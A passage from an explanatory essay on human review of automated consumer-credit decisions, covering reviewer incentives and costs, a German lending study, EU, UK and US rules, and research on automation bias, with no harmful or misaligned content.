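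In our case, correcting the data is better than overruling the result. The reviewer replaces the half-month's pay with the full month's and runs the model again. The estimate falls to 6%, and the application now meets the lender's ordinary standard for approval. The reviewer has supplied the missing fact and left the calculation to the model, which is presumably better at it. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse has to guess how much the corrected income matters.

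*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses computability theory, the mathematical study of what a procedure can compute, to distinguish arrangements of roughly this kind. Trivial monitoring is at one extreme. A single human action at the end of the process comes next, and resembles the reviewer with two buttons. Involved interaction between person and system goes further, and resembles correcting an input, seeing the new result and perhaps asking again. The paper argues that safety and legal status both vary greatly between such set-ups, so "a human in the loop" describes any one of them poorly.

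Collecting more information burdens the customer. A reviewer may need to telephone the applicant about an unusual figure, and the Dutch authority warns that this can itself affect the person significantly. Data protection law also limits what a lender may collect. Routinely asking a thousand applicants for six months of bank statements would intrude on all of them, even if it helped only a hundred.

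Even a well-informed reviewer may not act. Formal authority to approve is of little use if approving is bad for the reviewer's career. In one of the authority's examples, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A lender can have the same effect without any such instruction, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally visible. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 applicants, each with a true default probability of 6%. On average 94 repay and 6 do not, and the lender earns

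94 × 400 − 6 × 3,600 = £16,000.

The reviewer now has six defaults on record. If the reviewer had refused all 100, the lender would have lost that £16,000 of profit, but nobody would have noticed. A cautious employee could easily conclude that refusing is safer.

To remove this penalty, the lender can compare a reviewer's defaults with the number it expected from those approvals, and treat six in 100 as normal. It can also drop any limit on departures from the recommendation. It should require the same written reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, because a tired reviewer has a motive to agree if only disagreement requires a form.

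A precise score can also put a subtler pressure on reviewers. The authority imagines an assessor who interviews a job candidate and finds little sign of leadership, although the algorithm has given the candidate a 9. The assessor may doubt a judgment that is hard to put into words when it conflicts with a precise number. Lenders can reduce this pressure by accepting ordinary reasons for overriding the score. "The payslip covers only half a month" should be enough, without an argument about the model's coefficients.

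### What enough time costs

A reviewer could plausibly open the documents, check the income and debts, and write down a reason in fifteen minutes. Suppose the lender's 10,000 applications arrive in one month and an hour of a reviewer's time costs £30.

| Arrangement | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief look at referred cases | 1,000 | 2 | 33 | £1,000 |
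| Full review of referred cases | 1,000 | 15 | 250 | £7,500 |
| Full review of all refused or referred cases | 4,000 | 15 | 1,000 | £30,000 |

If a full-time employee has about 140 hours a month for casework, the brief look takes a quarter of one employee's time, full review of the referred cases takes nearly two employees, and full review of all 4,000 cases takes about seven. Fully reviewing every case takes 30 times as long as the brief look, which explains much of the temptation to keep human reviewers but give them less time per case.

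A reviewer can spot the error in our applicant's payslips in two minutes, but doesn't know beforehand to look there rather than in the bureau file, the rent or the list of debts. After reading the top of the screen, the reviewer may have time to open only one document, and will miss the error if it is in another.

A lender would also want to know whether the extra review time pays for itself. An applicant with a 6% default probability brings an expected profit of £160. If every wrongly refused applicant would bring the same profit, full review of the referred cases would cost £6,500 more than the brief look and would have to correct at least 41 more wrong refusals to break even. The detection rate would have to rise from 20% to 61%, which is a large improvement to expect from a new screen and more time, though not obviously impossible.

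Extending full review to the 3,000 automatic refusals is much harder to justify commercially. It costs a further £22,500, and the 150 wrong refusals among them are worth at most £24,000, so reviewers would have to find 141 of the 150 to cover the cost. Even this calculation overstates the benefit. The applicant from earlier whose estimate falls from 17% to 9% brings an expected profit of only £40. Reviewers with more freedom will also approve some people they should have refused, and each extra approval of someone with a true 12% risk loses £80.

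These calculations leave out the applicant's loss from a refusal, since the applicant may pay more elsewhere or go without the loan. So a lender that cares only about profit might pay for good review of cases near its cut-off, but probably not of every case. Anyone who wants every case reviewed well has to make the lender pay for it or find a cheaper alternative.

Giving reviewers enough time also doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. At fifteen minutes a case, a reviewer handles about 30 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and on average three of them contain a wrong recommendation. From the other 27, the reviewer learns that the model is usually right. The Dutch draft treats routine and workload as separate topics, which seems correct because the work can still be monotonous when the queue is shorter.

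For the same reason, the lender has to check whether its changes have worked. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guidance calls for documented policies, training and monitoring, using measures such as override rates. An override rate alone won't show whether the overrides were right. A firm could learn more from seeded cases, which are test cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong.

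### How German lenders use human judgment

Most of the argument so far concerns how review could work. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examined how people take part in consumer lending in Germany, covering loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers, most of them at HIIG, began with a literature search, then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer groups and other organisations. Finally, they conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of these experts worked for lenders, and the other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers and people from Schufa and the German financial regulator, BaFin. After each of the three rounds, the researchers revised a diagram of the people, systems and steps involved, from which they derived the factors that seemed to influence decisions.

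The researchers found managers who set the rules, IT staff who put them into the system, front-desk advisors who help customers apply, and risk analysts who take the uncertain cases. They had expected to find one person responding to one recommendation. They compared what these four groups do with nine roles that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price had identified for humans in automated processes.

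Front-desk advisors mainly have what those scholars call an interface role, which here means helping customers enter their finances correctly. They do this before any score exists, so they can prevent errors that a later reviewer might miss. An advisor who asked our applicant when she had started her job could have corrected the half-month's pay before the model used it. The same correction would also have helped the second applicant, whose 17% estimate led to an automatic refusal that no reviewer saw.

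Risk analysts take over when the system shows a yellow light. Züger and colleagues treat this as an extension of the "resilience" role, which originally meant stepping in only when a system broke down. The analyst considers additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the system's recommendation, which is close to what supporters of well-designed review want.

The researchers also propose a new role, *special case handling*, in which an employee recognises that a case does not fit the system and deals with it another way. A bank employee recalled processing a home loan manually for parents on parental leave. An advisor described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover those ten months, but the system recorded him only as having no income.

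The severance case shows a limit of relying on the model to refer cases to people. Züger and colleagues recommend that systems be able to refer uncertain cases, and they consider the yellow light a good example. But the system does not treat "no income" as uncertain, and the advisor expected it always to produce a negative decision. The man needed an advisor who could recognise his situation and overrule the result. The researchers also recommend allowing such exceptions, which may matter more than the yellow light for people with unusual finances.

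These exceptions depend heavily on contact with staff. One expert complained that online applications have no free text field, so a customer may have nowhere to enter a fact that explains the rest of the application. As lending moves online, customers increasingly have to do the advisor's work of describing their circumstances in the form's terms, usually without knowing which entries matter.

The researchers identify seven factors that affect the people and seven that concern the technology, many of which can help or hinder. Analysts benefit from real latitude, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. Experience speeds up the work and helps people see where to look, but routine can lead to unthinking mistakes. One advisor complained of colleagues who turn down a business customer because another company in the same sector once defaulted. A bonus tied to lending volume encourages different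 decisions from one tied to accurate forecasts. Employees who fear serious consequences for an individual mistake may be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

The most striking obstacle was that many employees did not understand the system. Managers explained that it used fixed rules, while staff who worked with it every day called it AI, and some lending experts greatly overestimated its abilities. A reviewer who thinks the system has learned subtle patterns from millions of customers may defer to what is actually a rule written by a manager. This problem is easy to fix, because a lender could explain to its reviewers in an afternoon which facts the system uses and which it ignores.

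The study is good evidence of how lenders organise the work and what their employees believe about it, but much weaker evidence that review corrects errors. The researchers did not examine a sample of loan files or compare decisions with and without a reviewer. Over half of the interviewees worked for lenders, and people tend to remember a case where they understood a severance payment more readily than the 50 refusals they confirmed that week. A credit risk expert's assurance that people make the decisions describes the expert's understanding of the process, not a measured override rate.

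It also seems to conflict with the Wiesbaden court's finding in the Schufa case that poor scores nearly always led to refusal. The two accounts could both be true if analysts use their judgment freely on yellow cases and advisors occasionally save an applicant from refusal, but these decisions have little effect on the overall refusal rate. Checking this would require a count of the cases.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

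The EU has written part of this view into its AI Act, which sets requirements for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The list of high-risk systems in Annex III includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, such as models that estimate default risk for consumer loans. It excepts systems that detect financial fraud, such as models that score card payments for fraud.

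Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The stated aim, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes in its draft, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In proportion to the circumstances, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for faults;
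- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 adds duties for the firm that uses the system. A lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Together, the two articles cover several of the conditions in the Dutch guidance. They also divide responsibility sensibly, because a vendor can design the screen to show the source of the income figure, but only the lender can stop punishing reviewers for approvals.

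Making someone aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. Our reviewer could complete a course on the subject and still have only two minutes per case. Article 14 also does not require a person to consider every application. A lender might satisfy it with trained staff who monitor the 3,000 automatic refusals as a group and can switch the model off, but each refusal would still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

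The Act may also not cover some of the lending that Züger and colleagues describe. Under its recitals, systems that only follow rules defined by people do not count as AI. If German lenders do use fixed rules written by their managers, their systems may fall outside Article 14, even if the bureau score that feeds into them falls within it. It is less clear whether simple statistical scores count as AI.

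The fraud exception leaves a larger gap for bank customers. Someone whose bank freezes her account may be unable to pay her rent the next day, which can be worse than being refused a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to the freeze, but the AI Act's oversight duties do not cover the bank's fraud model. The need for speed and the harm fraud does to customers support the exception, but they are weaker reasons on the third day of a freeze than in its first few seconds.

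Lenders don't have to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

### What US bank examiners consider

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has taken a looser approach. Its examiners can use *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November for evaluating how banks use AI in activities that include credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean what they previously called artificial intelligence, and the term covers ordinary systems.

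The OCC's central principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, with tighter limits on autonomy and "more direct human oversight" for higher-consequence uses. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees draft documents, so risk is not the same as technical sophistication. A lender therefore can't escape scrutiny under this principle merely because its rules are simple, which avoids one difficulty with the AI Act.

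Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework describes two forms of oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a *human on the loop*, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The right level of involvement may depend on the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse an action, and the volume of cases.

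Examiners may also ask whether oversight is real. According to National Law Review, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate an output and to reject, change or halt it. It adds that an approval may not be meaningful if the reviewer does little more than click a button. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that high volumes of approvals, or too little time to intervene, may undermine oversight. An examiner could reasonably ask our lender how it reviews 1,000 cases in 33 hours.

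Despite these similarities, the framework gives customers no rights. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC issued it as a resource for examiners, with no new regulatory expectations or enforceable standards, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners can raise concerns under existing risk management or compliance rules, but a refused applicant can't cite the framework to demand that someone look at her payslips.

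It also applies less directly to ordinary credit scores than its list of activities suggests. The OCC explains in a footnote that its separate principles on model risk cover models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to those that are. A conventional model that calculates a default probability would mostly fall under the older principles. The OCC (2026) and its fellow agencies say they plan to request information on model risk management, including banks' use of AI, so this division may change.

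The OCC's illustrative risk tiers show why it matters who decides whether human review is real. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC gives "real-time credit decisioning" as an example of the highest tier, Critical, and "SI-assisted underwriting" (underwriting means assessing an applicant before lending) as an example of the next one, High. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to recommend refusals and an employee confirms each one in a few seconds. The bank would naturally call this assisted underwriting. But if the employee never judges the cases, the bank has obtained a lower risk rating for a review that does not take place. An examiner who relies on the bank's label would then apply less scrutiny to a system that needs more.

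## The view that other safeguards should replace case-by-case review

Some critics would stop relying on the reviewer, however well a lender designs the queue. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that institutions should justify an algorithm and test human oversight of it before adopting it. By contrast, data protection and consumer credit law often accepts that software will refuse people, and gives refused customers notice, reasons, a chance to respond and human intervention on request. Green thinks a right to later review protects people poorly, so his argument also counts against much of this legal approach.

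### Green's two objections to required oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of public bodies' algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. His first objection is that all of them depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but in most of the experiments he cites, people judged its output badly.

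Green also thinks the task is badly conceived. A lender adopts a model because it predicts default better than employees do, and then asks the same employees to find its bad predictions. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. That seems right when a reviewer only has a hunch that 12% is too high. It is less convincing in our applicant's case, because her reviewer only has to notice that a payslip covers half a month, which doesn't require predicting better than the model.

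Green would improve or stop using a model that needs frequent correction. Suppose part-month payslips cause 60 of the example lender's 250 wrong refusals. A check that converts part-month pay into a monthly figure before scoring would prevent all 60, including those that never reach a reviewer. The reviewers correct only 20 errors of any kind.

Green's second objection is that required oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to address them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, and that judges' discretion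 does not make a score that does change sentences any more accurate. A lender makes a similar claim if it says both that its model improves lending and that its reviewers decide for themselves.

Oversight also gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Green notes that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Our lender could likewise discipline the reviewer who confirmed the applicant's rejection, even though a manager had allowed only two minutes for the case.

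The evidence for this second objection is thinner. Green shows officials citing human oversight to defend their systems, but he does not measure whether they would have chosen better systems without it. Weak review can also be better than none. If the lender gains £160 from each of the 20 applicants whom reviewers rightly approve and loses £80 on each of the 10 whom they wrongly approve, it gains £2,400 from reviews that cost £1,000. Green could answer that this gain is not worth it if the reviewers' presence persuades the lender and its supervisor to leave the other 230 wrong refusals uncorrected.

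### Proof before adoption

Under Green's alternative, an agency first writes a report that justifies using the algorithm, and then the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it.

The report has to show that the algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as predictive policing. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

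| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Most applications for a £5,000 loan probably belong in the left-hand column, since Green thinks algorithms may suit pure prediction problems. The man in the German study whose severance payment would last until his pension began belongs in the right-hand column. A lender therefore can't put all consumer credit in one column. It has to recognise the unusual applicants first, and its referral rule already does this badly.

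If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green proposes laboratory experiments with lay people, then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch. He would presume that oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. Our lender could give its future reviewers two minutes for each of 200 old applications, including 50 with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If they corrected only 10 of the 50, the lender would know before launch that it should redesign the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

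This is compatible with much of the Dutch guidance. Green accepts that better design might help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output. He doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem, and he wants evidence before anyone relies on the result.

The second stage is harder to transfer to a bank. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He writes about governments, although he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A private lender has no council, and publishing a full report could reveal its methods to competitors and fraudsters. The lender could instead submit the report to its financial supervisor for expert review, but customers would then have no say.

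Even if a supervisor fully approved the model, each applicant it wrongly refused would still need a way to get that refusal corrected. The example model wrongly refuses 250 of 10,000 applicants, or 2.5%, and a supervisor might reasonably accept that rate.

### UK safeguards after an automated decision

Articles 22B to 22D of the UK GDPR now regulate automated decisions. Under Article 22B, a firm that uses sensitive data in such decisions needs the customer's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. The article also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved purposes that includes preventing crime. A bank whose fraud model freezes accounts without human involvement therefore needs a different legal basis.

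Article 22C requires the firm to give the customer information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations that add detail to these safeguards or specify when human involvement counts as meaningful.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the regulator's March draft guidance, interprets the duty to inform quite strictly. A general privacy notice is not enough, because the customer needs to know what influenced her own result. For a loan, this might include the data the lender used, the period it covered, the risk factors and the system's decision. The period would be especially useful to the second applicant, whom the model refused at 17%. She would see the mistake at once if her letter gave her monthly income as £1,100, based on a payslip for 15 to 31 May, but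 could hardly find it if the letter only cited "low income relative to debts".

She could then send the lender her contract and ask for a person to look at the case. The ICO's draft sets much the same standard for this later review as for human involvement before a decision, and adds that the reviewer should consider any new evidence from the customer. The customer has to be able to start the review herself, so a spot check does not count.

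The firm has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex or the customer has made several. That is far too slow for someone who can't pay rent because the bank has frozen her account, though it may be tolerable for someone who wants a loan for a new kitchen.

### What the EU Court requires a firm to explain

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how little a firm might tell a customer who asks it to explain an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this did not explain her score, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already given her enough information.

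CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert. He thought the company should disclose her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also thought it should supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The EU Court of Justice ruled that a customer must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Giving her only the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

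Whether the second applicant learns of the error depends on which difference the lender chooses to report. With a full month's pay, her estimate would have been 9% and the lender would have approved her. Without the missed phone bill, it would have been 12% and a reviewer would have received the case. Both statements are true, but only the first would point her to the error. So a lender could give an accurate explanation that doesn't reveal the mistake, unless it also lists the income and other data it used.

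### The Consumer Credit Directive

The rights under Article 22 of the GDPR depend on whether a decision was solely automated, and a refused customer can rarely find that out. The EU has avoided this problem for much of consumer lending with the new Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). It gave governments until 20 November 2025 to adopt national rules, which apply from 20 November 2026.

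The operative provision is Article 18(8) of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers and repealing Directive 2008/48/EC* (2023). It applies "where the creditworthiness assessment involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer then has "the right to request and obtain from the creditor human intervention", which has three parts:

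- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to express her point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

These rights apply when the assessment "involves" automated processing, so our first applicant has them even if a reviewer studied her file for an hour, because a model produced the 12%. Nobody has to establish what the reviewer did. The lender must also inform consumers of the right, and Article 18(9) requires it to tell a refused applicant without delay that it has refused her. Where applicable, it must also tell her that the assessment "is based on" automated processing, and explain her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. A lender might argue that "based on" is narrower than "involves", but it would still have to inform her of the right.

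Other parts of Article 18 help improve the decision. The lender must use relevant and accurate information on income and expenses, verify it appropriately, and not rely only on credit history. If the lender refuses credit because of a database search, Article 19 requires it to tell the applicant the result and which database it consulted.

The directive generally covers consumer credit up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" loans, but not mortgages, frozen accounts or blocked payments. Consumers also depend on their own country's legislation, because a directive does not normally bind a private lender directly. If a government is late in passing that legislation, a refused borrower may have to wait. The law therefore has to be checked country by country, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the national measures that governments have notified.

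Spanish legal scholars have reservations. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, considers it debatable whether the three safeguards are effective and thinks they may do little for consumers. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Tratamiento automatizado de datos en la concesión de crédito*, argues that the GDPR needs to complement the directive. That seems right, since the directive lets consumers ask for a review but does not restrict automated refusals.

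### Specific reasons in the United States

US law entitles refused applicants to reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. It can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

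The official commentary on the regulation addresses almost exactly the arrangement at our lender. If the score alone leads to refusal, the lender must draw its reasons from the factors in the score. If the application falls into a "gray band" and an employee refuses it after a separate assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and that assessment. This is a problem for a lender that rubber-stamps, because a reviewer who has not assessed the case has no reasons of her own to add.

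The reasons can be short, however. The commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Our applicant might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and believe it, because it does not state which income figure the lender used. Regulation B also gives her no right to have a person reconsider the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her bureau file, but the misreading of her payslip is not an error in that file.

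| Law | What triggers it | Reasons | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated significant decision | Provided by the firm | On request |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated significant decision | On request | On request, if the firm relies on contract or consent |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment involves automated processing | On request | On request |
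| Regulation B | Refusal of credit | With the refusal or on request | No right |

### Fines for unexplained refusals

German authorities have fined at least two financial firms over automated credit card refusals. In *Computer sagt Nein* (2023), the Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI) announced a €300,000 fine against a bank, which Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies as Deutsche Kreditbank. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income, who then asked why. "Those affected must be able to understand the automated decision," the Berlin commissioner said, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

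The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) reported a larger fine, €492,000, in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). An unnamed financial company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit. When they asked for reasons, it did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process, and the company accepted it.

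Both firms paid for failing to explain refusals, so the duties that come with automation have some force. But both cases involved people who asked questions and had good reason to think something had gone wrong. An applicant with a few missed payments may assume the computer was right. The Hamburg announcement does not mention whether any of the customers eventually got a card.

PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled against KSV1870, a credit agency whose score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer. The authority ordered both companies to disclose information and went further by restricting the processing. This case, too, began with a complaint, filed by the privacy group noyb on the customer's behalf.

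### How many errors customers could correct

Suppose our lender dismisses its reviewers and openly automates all 4,000 refusals, of which 250 are wrong. It tells everyone about the right to human intervention. The share of wrong refusals it corrects is the share of wrongly refused applicants who ask for a review, multiplied by the share of those requests that lead to a correction.

| Wrongly refused applicants who ask | Reviewer corrects 20% | Reviewer corrects 60% | Reviewer corrects 90% |
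|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 15% | 3% | 9% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 8% | 24% | 36% |

The old reviewers corrected 8% of all wrong refusals. If the people who handle requests are no better at finding errors, two in five wrongly refused applicants would have to request a review to match that rate. If they correct 60% of the wrong refusals they review, about one in seven or eight wrongly refused applicants would have to request one.

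There appear to be no published figures on how many refused borrowers in the UK or the EU request human intervention, or how often lenders then reverse the refusal. In its draft, the ICO tells firms to monitor the outcomes of these reviews, so lenders that follow it will have at least some of the figures. Until lenders publish them, outsiders cannot tell which cell of the table is realistic.

Green gives reasons to expect low figures. Many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, they can ask only after the decision has harmed them, and the process may be slow. He also expects the later reviewer to be as bad at judging the algorithm as an earlier one would be. She might do worse, because the refusal is already the firm's official position and reversing it means admitting a mistake.

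But she has an advantage over an ordinary reviewer, because the customer can tell her where to look. A reviewer with 1,000 files doesn't know which one records only half of a customer's monthly pay. A customer who writes "I earn £2,200, not £1,100" identifies the file and the figure to check. The explanation matters so much because a customer who doesn't know what the lender got wrong can only ask it to reconsider.

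Anyone can also request a review, including the second applicant, whose 17% estimate meant that no reviewer saw her case. These reviews are fairly cheap. If 10% of the 4,000 refused applicants asked for one and each took fifteen minutes, the lender would pay £3,000, compared with £7,500 for a full review of its referral queue.

These safeguards don't help customers who don't know that a decision has been made. A bank may use a model to decide not to offer someone a higher credit limit, and she will probably never hear about it. A bank that suspects money laundering may be legally barred from telling a customer why it has frozen her account. In such cases, a right to request a review can't replace having someone at the bank review decisions unprompted.

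### What a lender can avoid through nominal review

The best reply to these doubts is that a brief human review can currently leave a customer with fewer safeguards after the decision than no review would. Suppose a lender in the UK records the first applicant's refusal as a human decision because a reviewer spent two minutes on it. The lender then sends her no decision-specific information under Article 22C and offers her no human intervention. The second applicant, whom the model refused without a reviewer, gets both. The review gave the first applicant a small chance of correction before the decision but took away a better-informed chance afterwards.

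If the reviewer only rubber-stamped the refusal, the decision was legally still solely automated and the safeguards apply. But the applicant can't see what the reviewer did, and the lender has little reason to investigate. When a refusal is openly automated, there is at least no doubt about which duties the lender owes her.

But the lender could keep its reviewers and also offer the safeguards to all 3,970 people it refuses. If 15% of the 230 who remain wrongly refused asked for a review, and 60% of those reviews corrected the error, about 21 more people would get their loans. Adding the 20 whom the reviewers already help makes 41 of the 250, or 16%, which is twice the present share. On these assumptions, the later safeguards are worth having, but they are a weak reason to abolish earlier review.

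The Consumer Credit Directive comes close to this combination, because a lender can't avoid the directive's duties by adding a reviewer. UK ministers could use Article 22D to narrow the same loophole, for instance by specifying that a reviewer who never opens the applicant's documents is not meaningfully involved. Enforcing that rule would still require checking which reviewers open the documents.

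## Do reviewers notice the model's mistakes?

A reviewer who opens an applicant's documents may still miss what is wrong in them. The example lender's reviewers correct 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations they receive, but that figure is invented. Studies of the same problem among bank staff, consumers, doctors and child-welfare workers have produced widely different results, even within a single experiment.

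The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". By that standard, both missed errors and wrong overrides count against reviewers.

### Why reviewers agree

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) review earlier research that divides mistakes from automation bias into two kinds. A reviewer makes a *commission error* by following a wrong recommendation, such as one to refuse our applicant. A fraud analyst makes an *omission error* by ignoring a suspicious transfer because the model did not flag it. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make people rely more on the system, while being accountable for their decisions seems to make them rely on it less.

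*Anchoring* is a tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Suppose a reviewer who saw only our applicant's documents would put her default risk at 6%. If the reviewer sees the model's 12% first and settles on a weighted average, with weight w on the model's estimate, the result is

12w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 6w.

This exceeds the 10% break-even point whenever w is above two thirds. So the reviewer could read the payslips correctly and still refuse her by giving too much weight to a number the model calculated from the wrong income.

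Routine agreement can also be fairly sensible. In the example queue, 900 of the 1,000 recommendations are right. Suppose a quick look makes a reviewer uneasy about 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 180 of the 900 right ones. Only 60 of those 240 doubts, or 25%, are justified. On the earlier figures, the lender gains £160 from each refusal it rightly overturns and loses £80 on each one it wrongly overturns, so acting on every doubt would cost it

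180 × 80 − 60 × 160 = £4,800.

A reviewer who learns to ignore vague doubts is saving the lender money, but will also confirm those 60 wrong refusals.

A specific contradiction is much more useful. Suppose the payslips conflict with the recorded income in 40 of the wrong recommendations and only 9 of the right ones. If the lender gains £160 for each wrong recommendation overturned and loses £80 for each right one, overturning all 49 would gain it 40 × £160 − 9 × £80 = £5,680. This suggests that telling reviewers to be more sceptical will achieve little unless they also have something to check.

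A reviewer who finds such evidence may still hesitate for fear of blame if the applicant defaults. In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) studied 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard proposed a rating from 1 (safest) to 15, which a manager could change. Managers often did so, and they chose a riskier rating more often than a safer one. Employers judge these managers by how much risk they take, so the pattern may partly reflect self-protection. The researchers did not test whether the changes were right. They also found that software could reproduce the managers' final ratings with over 95% accuracy, so much of the managers' apparent individual judgment was predictable.

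### Why reviewers reject good advice

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments on the causes of algorithm aversion. In some, people relied less on an algorithm after watching it repeat a mistake, and in others, giving people some control over the output reduced their resistance. Harding and Vasconcelos mention a study in which managers at a large bank saw an algorithm's insights into loan performance, and most did not change their beliefs.

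The type of task also seems to matter. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit, where a person could in principle establish the truth. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best model is often wrong. Reviewing a loan application involves both kinds of task. Checking whether a payslip covers half a month is diagnostic, while judging whether the applicant will repay is a forecast. A reviewer could therefore trust the recorded income too much and the default estimate too little.

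### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In Italy and Germany, 528 people added up numbers for five minutes and played a trust game, in which each borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return. The researchers trained hiring models to predict who would do well at the sums and lending models to predict who would return the most. A "fair" version of each model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured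 men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. Those with a model also saw how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed better.

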